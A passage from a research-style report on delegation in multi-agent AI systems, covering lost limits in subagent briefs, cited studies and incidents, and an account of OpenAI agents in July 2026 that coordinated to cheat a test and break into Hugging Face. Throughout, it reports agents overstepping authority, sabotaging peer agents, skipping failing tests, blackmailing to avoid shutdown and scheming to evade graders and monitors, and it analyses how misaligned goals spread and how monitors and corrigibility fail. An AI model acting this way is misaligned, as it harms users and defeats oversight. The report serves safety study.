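The choice of model mattered more. Groups of 80 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed around 900 changes to the program but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

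The same post describes a clearer test of combining information, in which Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents held pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups had no orchestrator, but an orchestrator faces a similar problem when one subagent's report contradicts the rest. The large difference between models suggests that findings about combining reports, including those in *SwarmBench*, could go out of date quickly.

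Stronger models also seem to write more complete briefs. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build AI agents for businesses. An orchestrator interviewed a simulated business user, then wrote instructions for a coding subagent that saw nothing else. About 10% of builds lost the exact names of the data fields that the finished agent had to accept or return, and a wrong name can make such an agent unusable. Weaker models lost these names more often, and the strongest never did. With the benchmark's self-improvement step turned off, Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in this divided system and 51.7% in Claude Code, which doesn't impose the same handoff.

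However, the simulated user gave many details only when asked, and Opus 5 uncovered 65% of them. People doing the same tasks uncovered at least 88% in ten of thirteen scored attempts, usually by going back to the user repeatedly as they worked. Opus 5 could put everything it knew into a brief, but it often hadn't asked enough questions to know what the user wanted.

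## Do a user's limits travel with the delegated objective?

A user's limits often don't reach the subagent. An orchestrator has to put an objective in its brief, because a subagent without one has nothing to do, but the orchestrator can leave out a limit and still get back work that looks finished.

### Where limits get left behind

Standing rules can get lost in delegation, as can one-off instructions like the charity manager's. Most Claude Code subagents load a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, but the built-in subagents Explore and Plan skip it, according to Anthropic's documentation. A rule in that file, such as "never email suppliers", would reach those two only if the orchestrator repeated it.

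People leave many of their limits unstated. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which implies a size, a budget and a rough delivery date.

Even a limit that the orchestrator passes on word for word may be useless to a subagent that lacks the information to apply it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, calls this *decidability loss*. Suppose the charity's £1,500 had to cover food as well as the room. Neither the venue subagent nor the catering subagent could tell whether the total was too high, because each would have only its own prices. *SARC* proposes applying such a rule at the level closest to the action that still has the necessary information, which here is the orchestrator. That works if the orchestrator adds up the prices before any booking, but not if the subagents can book on their own.

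### Requirements that turn into remarks

A limit can also stay in the text but lose its force. The position paper *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this *constraint drift*. Sun, Wang and colleagues measured it in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), using invented office tasks that each had an unmet condition ruling out some action. In one task, someone wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline, but security staff haven't approved sharing it outside the company.

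One model call read the full record and correctly identified the missing approval. A second wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action using the handoff but not the full policy. In the vendor example, the handoff described the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The third call acknowledged that approval was missing but asked to send the summary anyway.

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, varying how the handoff was written:

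| Type of handoff | Handoffs that weakened the limit | Runs that chose a forbidden action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Limit copied across in full | 0% | 0% |
| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Work condensed over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Work condensed in a format that kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Existing plan or deadline placed before the limit | 65.3% | 29.2% |

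These rates come from tests in which researchers pushed handoffs in a particular direction, so they don't measure how often orchestrators weaken limits unprompted. The researchers also told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as no obstacle, which makes forbidden actions more likely. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened the limit in 22.7% of runs but never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with thinking mode on, chose one in 58.3%.

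The results were more encouraging when the researchers repaired the handoffs. They reused 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, that had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. When they added back the order to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what the agent could do instead, the rate fell to zero. In a related test with newly written handoffs, adding only the order to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, but adding only the missing condition left the rate at 73.4%. This is partly because the last agent's instructions told it to respect an explicit block. Still, it suggests that the charity's orchestrator should write "don't contact any venues" and not just "the trustees haven't approved the date".

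Telling the last agent to check for authorization cut forbidden actions to 1.6%. But this didn't repair the damaged handoff, so another agent that read it without the same instruction could still take a forbidden action.

An orchestrator could avoid rewriting the user's limits by giving the subagent its whole context, but this can pass on conclusions that the orchestrator has since abandoned. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu, 2026) found that inheriting the full context made some smaller models perform worse.

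### How often do agents exceed their authority?

Agents can overstep even when they can read the user's own request. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of runs. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task includes the user's instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user hasn't authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

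The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could take the unauthorised action but could also finish the task in a permitted way. The researchers checked that nothing the agents could read revealed the limit. The study therefore mostly measures whether agents infer limits, which a subagent also has to do when its brief omits them.

Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups, attempted every task, for a total of 6,864 runs. The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across these combinations. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, so completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures, such as a permitted route that took more steps than a shortcut,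 and in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions planted in the environment.

Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often on some tasks than others. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, the first question came after the first unauthorised action.

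Zhang and colleagues report no runs with subagents, so the 19.2% is a rate for agents working directly from a user's instruction. They limited runs to five minutes and 35 turns, and warn that failures after long chains of delegation may not appear in their results. Subagents might do worse because they don't see the user's instruction, or better because they often have fewer tools and a narrower job.

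### Finished tasks that users objected to

Users report similar problems in their own work. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They found 6,623 failures in which an agent departed from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task, excluding complaints that the agent wasn't capable enough. They sorted these failures into 23 categories, a scheme they call MANDATE.

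In some cases, the agent met the target but went against the user's expectations. One user asked for failing software tests to pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. Another judged an agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it began marking tickets resolved before customers confirmed the fix. A third wanted advice about a piece of writing, but the agent started rewriting it.

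Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the reported failures and departed from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan, in 11.5%. They acted on things outside the task in 7.5% and took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%. Only 42 reports, or 0.6%, concerned agents that exceeded the user's wishes when delegating, for example by starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too many permissions.

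These are shares of complaints, not of tasks, and Reddit users are more likely to post about dramatic failures. The figure for delegation may also be an underestimate, because a user who sees only the final answer has little chance to notice what an orchestrator told its subagents. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

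### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when agents are given instructions that cannot all be carried out. It told three instances of the same Claude model to port one Python program, each to a different language. The instances initially had no information about one another. They worked for up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

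All the models quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue the fight.
- **Truce:** every agent agreed to a resolution.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

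Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. That last figure understates the agents' use of force, because in some runs with each Mythos model, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done.

Some truces were good for users, since the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Others were more dubious. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust.

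The experiment shows how far agents may go to follow an instruction literally. "Move this program to Rust" doesn't authorise attacking a colleague's work, and the models could recognise this. A Mythos Preview instance reasoned that locking the others out could harm real colleagues, and an Opus 4.8 instance later wrote that it had behaved badly. But this knowledge often didn't stop the agents before they had done damage.

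The three agents in the experiment were peers with no common orchestrator, so the experiment doesn't show limits getting lost in delegation. An orchestrator given all three instructions could have noticed that they conflicted, although people using separate orchestrators could recreate the problem. Anthropic also doesn't report a version in which it told the agents to leave other people's work alone, so the results don't show how much an explicit limit would have helped.

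### Stated limits and enforced limits

Agents don't always obey an explicit limit. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) gave written assignments to two instances of the same model, stating which resources belonged to each, but the software let either interfere with the other's resources. Like Anthropic's agents, these had no orchestrator. In the main experiment, three models never interfered unless a menu listed that action. When the menu listed the action and its benefit, and the reward depended on beating the other agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs.

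Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, crossed the limit in none of 100 runs, though Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. In their reasoning, they cited harm or fairness in about 88% of refusals and whose resource it was in about 28%. The result may not extend to limits like the charity's, because a polite enquiry to a venue doesn't look harmful.

Kanchi then added software that refused any action on a resource assigned to the other agent. With Sonnet 4.5, the number of runs in which the other agent missed an avoidable deadline fell from 15 of 40 to zero. But the software still let an agent exaggerate the urgency of its own work to get ahead in a shared queue, because this involved only the agent's own resource.

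To enforce the charity's limit, a developer could give the venue subagent tools for reading websites but none for submitting forms or sending email. Unless the developer specifies its tools, a subagent in Anthropic's developer kit inherits every tool available to subagents, according to Anthropic. The names of the settings can mislead. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, listing a tool as "allowed" approves its use in advance but doesn't remove the others, whereas a rule denying a tool holds in every permission mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that some looser permission modes, when set for the orchestrator, override a stricter mode set for its subagent.

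*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes making permissions shrink at each delegation. A *grant* lists what an agent may do (operations), where it may send information (sinks) and how many further levels of delegation it may create (depth). A subagent's grant must satisfy conditions that include:

operations(subagent) ⊆ operations(orchestrator)

sinks(subagent) ⊆ sinks(orchestrator)

depth(subagent) < depth(orchestrator)

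The symbol ⊆ means everything in the first set must also be in the second. If the venue subagent may only read, it can't give a helper permission to send. Reid and colleagues recommend the same narrowing, along with a fresh authorization check before each privileged action, so that an agent doesn't treat another agent's message as proof of permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds similar advice in several sources but describes it as an early design intuition, not a settled consensus.

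These systems can enforce a limit only after someone has translated it into permissions. The charity's orchestrator or its developer would have to recognise that "don't contact any venues yet" means removing the subagent's ability to send messages. Some limits are hard to express as permissions. A subagent may need to send enquiries to caterers but not venues, and a rule about being considerate doesn't correspond to any tool that could be removed.

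Claude Code's auto mode tries to handle such cases with a *classifier*, a separate model that approves or blocks actions based on what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that delegation makes this harder because the brief replaces the user's message in the subagent's context. Whatever the orchestrator asked for then appears to have the user's approval. The classifier therefore also checks the task when the orchestrator delegates it, and can block the delegation. It checks the subagent's actions again when the subagent finishes, but can then only attach a warning.

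In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let an agent overwrite the project's history.

The mistake in the charity's case could get past all three checks, or at least the two that can prevent harm. At delegation, the classifier would have the manager's instruction, but the brief it was checking would look harmless. When the subagent reached an enquiry form, the classifier might have the brief but not the manager's instruction. The final check might catch the mistake, but only after the venues had received the enquiries.

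## Do faithful subagents extend the reach of a goal held in one context?

Subagents that reliably carry out their briefs will also do so when their orchestrator has begun to pursue a harmful goal. The orchestrator might have picked up that goal in a single conversation, and no other instance of the model has to share it.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Musheno considers it unproven that models can develop a stable goal of undermining human control, rather than adopting it as a strategy only in certain contexts. The lack of such evidence is less reassuring if delegating to subagents can give a goal held in only one context enough reach.

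### The argument

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to prepare a safety report on a new product by Friday. Partway through, the orchestrator decides that the easiest way to deliver a favourable report is to hide the bad results. Its training gave it no general drive to deceive, and other instances of the same model are doing honest work elsewhere. But this instance has twenty subagents. The worry about such cases has four premises:

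1. An orchestrator acquires a harmful goal in one context.
2. Its briefs carry enough of that goal to direct useful work.
3. The subagents follow their briefs.
4. Their combined work achieves something that one instance could not.

If all four premises are true, a goal can have wide reach without being a cross-context goal. The argument does not establish how bad the result would be, which could be anything from a misleading report to a catastrophe. Each premise becomes harder to satisfy as the goal becomes more ambitious.

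### Where a harmful goal could come from

There is good evidence that models sometimes adopt harmful aims in particular situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in simulated scenarios. In experiments the year before, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These are case studies, so they don't show how often an orchestrator would do such things in ordinary work.

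Standard tests can miss a harmful goal that depends on context. Researchers have trained models that give harmless answers to simple questions, such as how to make a quick buck, but misbehave when a prompt contains cues from their earlier harmful training. Redwood Research suggests that the job itself could also be a trigger. An AI might consider an ambitious strategy for scoring well only when it is clearly working in the real world, with more computing power within reach and more people to influence. A test with none of these conditions would not reveal that strategy.

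The first premise is therefore well supported for modest goals, such as making a report look better than it should, but much more speculative for goals as large as taking over a company or a country.

### Subagents that hold only a fragment

One objection is that the subagents don't have the harmful goal. In the safety-report example, one subagent might sort test results by severity while another summarizes the results it was given, without either trying to mislead anyone.

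Subagents can extend the reach of a goal they don't share. The orchestrator has the whole plan and can combine accurate, honestly produced pieces into a misleading report. It only has to give the subagents their intermediate objectives, which a brief can usually state in a few sentences.

Still, subagents that each hold a fragment of the plan help the orchestrator less than subagents that shared its goal would. A subagent that is only sorting results has no reason to hide its work, and would presumably answer truthfully if an auditor asked which results were worst. It also can't adapt when the larger plan runs into trouble. Because the whole plan exists in only one context, someone can discover it by reading that context, and stopping that instance removes the only agent that knows how the pieces fit together. Twenty instances that all wanted to deceive the company would be much harder to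 deal with.

Forks are an exception, because they inherit whatever in the conversation led the orchestrator to the harmful goal. An ordinary subagent starts without that context. This safety benefit of isolation is easy to overlook because isolation also keeps much good intent from reaching the subagent.

### Will subagents refuse?

Subagents might refuse to help. A well-trained model would often decline a brief that openly asked for help hiding dangerous test results. There is also some evidence that agents can object to what their peers are doing, but it is only partly reassuring. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a group of Google DeepMind's mathematics agents in which other agents challenged one agent's exploit, but only after it had spread through a shared library.

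A subagent might not refuse part of a harmful task if that part looks harmless by itself. Anderson notes that monitors that check agents one at a time have a similar limitation.

If a subagent reports its refusal only to its orchestrator, the orchestrator can try another subagent. If each subagent independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of ten accepts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Subagents running on the same model would probably make similar decisions, so the true chance could be a good deal lower. Even so, a refusal offers far more protection if the software also reports it to a person.

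### What a group can do that one instance can't

*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with individual agents on 12 tasks. Some groups worked as a consultancy solving business problems, and others as a software development team. Groups of aligned models were better at achieving business goals than a single agent, but their solutions were more misaligned.

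This supports the fourth premise and also suggests that the first may not always be necessary. A group could produce a harmful result without any orchestrator deciding to pursue one. But succeeding at a consultancy task is very different from doing something catastrophic, so the study is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its possible size.

Other evidence suggests that a group's advantage is smaller. Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to find software vulnerabilities. In one, a swarm of agents coordinated and searched wherever vulnerabilities seemed easiest to find. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code. The swarm's agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability, but Anderson points out that the two approaches found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same number of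 tokens. A single instance with enough time might therefore have found many of them too.

Anderson argues, however, that real attacks benefit more from parallel work than this comparison suggests, because a group can take more actions before defenders respond. One agent can also prompt another to look for a specific weakness, which might help the group connect findings that would mean little separately.

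The searches were easy to run in parallel because one agent's missed bug didn't spoil another agent's work. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents depended on one another, as they do in large software projects. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for urgent work that is easy to divide, and weakest for long plans whose parts all have to fit together, such as those in many imagined takeovers.

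### How quickly a goal could spread down a hierarchy

Experiments have found that briefs and reports often lose what the requester wanted, so one might also hope that a harmful goal would fade before it spread far.

A simple model, for illustration only, shows when this would work. Suppose every agent that has taken up a goal briefs *b* others, and a share *f* of those take up the goal and pass it on. The expected number of agents with the goal at depth *d* is:

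N(d) = (bf)ᵈ

The orchestrator is at depth 0. If each agent briefs five others, the results for two values of *f* are:

| Share that takes up the goal | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Total below the orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 84 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.7 |

The goal spreads if *bf* is above 1 and dies out if *bf* is below 1. If each agent has five subagents, the threshold is a share *f* of 0.2.

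A depth of three matches Claude Code's default limit. But a full tree with five subagents per agent would contain 155 subagents, far more than Claude Code runs at once, so they would have to take turns.

Depth matters less than the formula suggests, because an orchestrator can brief many subagents directly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 allows up to 300. If an orchestrator briefed 300 subagents and only 15% took up its goal, 45 would still be working toward it. A low rate of uptake stops a goal from spreading through many layers but does little to limit its spread in a wide, shallow hierarchy.

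The share is also unlikely to stay constant. If it fell from 0.8 at the first layer to 0.5 at the second and 0.2 at the third, the expected number at depth 3 would be 10 instead of 64. It could also rise, for example if agents at lower levels joined in because they saw others already working toward the goal.

The most misleading assumption may be that agents decide independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of multi-agent systems, treats it as established that agents sharing a base model can fail together. Suppose there is a 15% chance that every agent in the tree takes up a goal and an 85% chance that none does. The average share of agents that take it up is still 0.15, but the expected number with the goal at depth 3 is 0.15 × 125, or about 19, compared with 0.4 in the table. Someone who tested a few agents and found an average share of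 0.15 could badly underestimate the danger.

Finally, the model counts the agents that have the goal, but subagents given only fragments of it can be enough to carry it out, and some agents matter more than others. Sixty-four subagents that can only read web pages may do less damage than one with permission to change a company's security settings.

Losing intent during delegation hinders some goals less than others, because limits get lost more easily than objectives. If an orchestrator's goal is harmful because it ignores a limit, the orchestrator can leave that limit out of its instructions. The subagents then serve that goal without having received anything that looks harmful.

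### The dilemma about explaining a purpose

Telling subagents why a task matters should help them serve the orchestrator's intent, whether that intent is good or bad. The charity's venue subagent could report the stairs once it knew about the wheelchairs. Similarly, a cooperative subagent that knows its orchestrator wants to hide bad test results can point out one that the orchestrator missed. Leaving purposes out of briefs would make harmful hierarchies less effective, but it could also lead ordinary ones to recommend venues that wheelchair users can't enter.

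An honest orchestrator, however, can explain its purpose in a sentence or two, while a dishonest one that reveals its real purpose gives every subagent a reason to refuse or alert someone. The dishonest orchestrator would often do better to give no purpose or invent an innocent one. Requiring briefs to state a purpose should therefore help honest orchestrators more, provided that subagents object to bad purposes and have some way to check whether the stated purpose is true.

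Software could provide part of that check by attaching the original requester's unedited message to each brief. In the safety-report example, the subagents would then see that the company had asked for a safety report, not a favourable one. This would not help if the harmful goal came from the requester. Protection would then depend on the subagents recognising the goal as harmful and refusing to serve it.

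How a subagent responds to a stated purpose depends partly on its training. A subagent that has learned only to satisfy its brief may ignore the purpose, whether good or bad, while one that has learned to serve its orchestrator's larger aims would use the explanation to do better work in both cases. The most useful subagent would take the purpose into account and also judge it, which is harder to train than obedience. Researchers could measure how well subagents do both by running the same harmless and harmful projects with and without truthful explanations, then counting how many of each the subagents completed, refused or reported.

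### When many instances fail together

So far, the harmful goal has started with one orchestrator. In August 2026, Anderson argued that context-dependent misalignment could also appear in many instances at about the same time. Anderson thinks the July attack on Hugging Face shows that goals tied to a context can be dangerous, because when one instance becomes misaligned, others are likely to follow.

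One of the two ways Anderson says this could happen is *agent-agent spread*, in which agents pass misaligned ideas or behaviour to each other. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the risks are currently easy to reduce, although Anderson thinks this may be partly because the ideas that would spread in real groups are hard to simulate. Other researchers have studied spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter out.

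In *environment-agent spread*, many agents work in the same place, such as a company's main code repository or a popular website, and something there makes each of them misaligned without their needing to communicate. The cause could be a deliberately planted trigger or an idea that happens to affect the model strongly. It could then affect every agent that encountered it, including orchestrators with subagents of their own.

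Anderson concludes that people should take the risk of "sudden turns" by large groups more seriously. One precaution is to monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever affects the agents is less likely to affect the monitor.

The argument also challenges a common kind of *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anderson says a safety case would fail if it rests on evidence that current models lack coherent goals across contexts, because correlated failures don't require such goals. Anderson still considers correlated failures less risky than coordinated *schemers*, AIs that hide their aims and watch for a chance to act on them.

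The harm a group does also depends on its goals. Anderson expects groups that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than the agents they came from. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of indirect takeover by agent swarms. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a group, ambitious goals may spread more because agents that hold them seek more influence. And if people or random events keep breaking groups up, the groups with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive.

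The case for recruitment is fairly plausible, but the rest is more speculative. Anderson acknowledges that the Hugging Face agents kept to an unambitious goal, and that it's unclear whether ambitious goals spread more readily when agents try equally hard to spread them. The argument also applies less directly to an official hierarchy, where the software provides an orchestrator's subagents and the orchestrator doesn't need to recruit them.

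### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic considered context-dependent misalignment in its August 2026 Risk Report. The report assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low".

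Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about from severe misalignment it might have missed, which could be either pervasive or limited to certain contexts. It considers the pervasive kind very unlikely, since it would probably have seen signs during training and testing. It is less certain about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because there would be fewer chances to see it. But it still expects little harm from it, for two reasons:

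- **Capability:** a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models aren't good enough.
- **Detection:** a model that tried to cause harm would probably try repeatedly, monitors would cover many of those attempts and catch at least one, and staff could then fix the problem.

Both reasons depend on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight without leaving evidence.

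If failures are correlated and hundreds of instances misbehave at once, monitors should have more chances to catch one, but staff would have less time to respond before the others did damage. If the monitor runs on a similar model and fails for the same reason, it would miss the misbehavior and staff would get no warning. Delegation also makes misbehavior harder to detect, because hundreds of actions by subagents may look like ordinary work even when the orchestrator's plan does not.

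Anderson calls the Risk Report generally thoughtful and its estimates of current risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates very widespread correlated failures. Anderson also expects that many of its arguments will no longer hold as models become more capable, especially with more multi-agent training.

Anthropic and Redwood Research had earlier disagreed about how much weight to give the problem. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview had a section on what limits the spread of complex plans and context-dependent misalignment. Redwood thought the analysis was largely good but complained that the overall risk assessment never referred to it, and recommended adding the spread of misalignment between instances as a separate risk pathway. The eight pathways Anthropic listed in August include poisoned training data, backdoors in code and persistent rogue deployments,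 all of which could help misalignment spread, but none is specifically about one instance influencing another.

Redwood agreed with Anthropic that Mythos Preview wasn't yet good enough at making and secretly carrying out long plans for this to be a serious danger. It expected that to change soon, and warned against relying on the absence of earlier incidents when each new model is more capable than the last.

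### Agents that would wait alone but not together

If a hierarchy starts to pursue something harmful, people will want to stop it. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One requirement in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is that any subagents an agent creates must also respect shutdown commands. Without it, an orchestrator could stop when told to while its subagents carried on. The requirement doesn't guarantee that a group of corrigible agents will be corrigible as a group.

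*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. It builds on a simple game in which an agent can act now, wait for a person to approve the action, or shut itself off. The agent is unsure whether the person would benefit from the action. Waiting lets the person block a harmful action, so an agent that trusts the person's judgement has good reason to wait.

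The researchers illustrate the problem with two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system may act, wait for human approval or shut off. In the table of payoffs, the first number in each cell is for system 1 and the second for system 2:

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 shuts off |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
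| **System 1 shuts off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. The same is true of system 2 when system 1 is off, so each system is corrigible alone. When both are on, the best outcome is for both to wait, which gives each 6. But if system 1 expects system 2 to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. Both acting is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own choice. So the two systems can end up acting without approval, even though each would wait if it were the only one on.

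That example involves rivals, but the main result applies even when the agents and the person all receive the same payoff. In this version, the person sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough about an action prefers not to risk asking. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it waits only when:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Here β measures how error-prone the agent thinks the person is. The agent is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when it thinks the person is more error-prone.

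Whether the agents remain corrigible together depends on how the values of their actions combine. If the value of both acting is the sum of the separate values, u₁ + u₂, agents that would wait alone also wait together, however many there are. They may not if the actions interact. Suppose σ² and β are both 1, so an agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent with μ = 0.4 waits when alone. But if both actions together are worth an extra 0.15 and the agent expects the other to act, its own action adds 0.55 on average. That is above the limit of 0.5, so it acts without asking.

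The work of agents in a hierarchy interacts in this way. For example, a venue is worth more once someone has arranged the catering. But Agrawal and colleagues did not model hierarchies or communication between agents, and most of their analysis covers only two agents. An orchestrator might reduce the problem by telling every subagent to wait, or worsen it by telling each one that the others have already started. The paper shows that testing each agent's willingness to wait isn't enough, but not how often real groups would fail. One remedy it suggests is to design systems so that the combined value of agents' actions is close to the sum of their separate values.

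### Reach and persistence

The remaining objection is that a goal held in one context should end with that context. When the orchestrator finishes or someone stops it, its subagents lose their source of instructions, and the next instance of the model starts fresh.

Delegation can weaken this limit. Depending on the software, agents briefed by a subagent may keep working after the orchestrator stops. Finished work can also remain in code, documents and memory files. A misleading safety report could affect a company's decisions for years, even after no AI system has any goal connected with it.

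A harmful effect can outlast the instance that caused it, but the goal behind it persists only if later instances take it up. Redwood Research describes how this could happen even though current models see only the input in front of them. An instance might leave signs of its aims in a shared codebase, or gain access to the memory files and system prompts that other instances read. Redwood considers ambitious long-term goals particularly likely to spread this way, because an instance with such a goal benefits when more instances work on it. An instance that cares only about its current task has less reason to recruit successors, but Redwood notes that it might take more risk of getting caught because it can't wait for a better opportunity.

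People can also interrupt a persisting goal if they notice it. Clark reports that in June 2026, OpenAI agents used a German website to share work and cheat on their tasks. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

The main versions of the catastrophe argument differ in how much they depend on reach, persistence and cross-context goals:

| Version | Wide reach | A goal that persists | A cross-context goal from training |
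| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A model hides the same aim everywhere and waits for an opportunity | Required when it acts | Required | Required |
| One orchestrator directs a fast operation with irreversible effects | Required | Not required after the run | Not required |
| Something in a shared environment makes many instances harmful at once | Required | Not required if the harm is quick | Not required |
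| A goal begins in one context and spreads through files or memory | Builds up over time | Required | Not required |

Evidence that models lack cross-context goals counts strongly against the version with a hidden aim, but much less against the other three. Faithful subagents are most relevant to the version with a single orchestrator.

That version is still demanding, because everything has to happen within one run. An orchestrator with the necessary access might have enough time to cause irreversible damage, such as destroying data or releasing something dangerous. A takeover is harder to fit within one run, because whoever seizes power also has to keep it. If the orchestrator's goal disappeared when its run ended, nothing would be left to hold on to that power unless it had already passed the goal to instances that would outlast it.

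## What does the July 2026 Hugging Face attack show about delegated goals?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shows that delegation can happen on a large scale without anyone designing it. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the platform while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had made any of them an orchestrator or given them subagents, but some began handing out assignments, and other agents often carried these out and passed parts of the work on.

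Wijk and colleagues give the most detailed account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, studying the agents' messages and the transcripts of about 1,300 runs.

### From separate tests to a shared project

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent is given software with a known weakness and told to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't lead to the data, and the instructions ruled out any other route. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and while doing so noticed signs of one another in a software service they all used.

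On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents used the service to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

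Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. They held off on submitting such answers because they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the grader would check how they got each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting them.

The agents' larger aim was to pass. They wrongly assumed that the grader would examine their methods, so they adopted the intermediate objective of finding out how it worked and getting past it. Most of the group's work over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, served this objective, which they didn't need. The same kind of false assumption can spoil an ordinary delegation.

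### A self-appointed orchestrator

About ten hours after the message board opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but was allowed to do far more computing before its run ended. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the end of the name the agent had chosen. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a file of notes, so the project could continue after the founder's own run ended.

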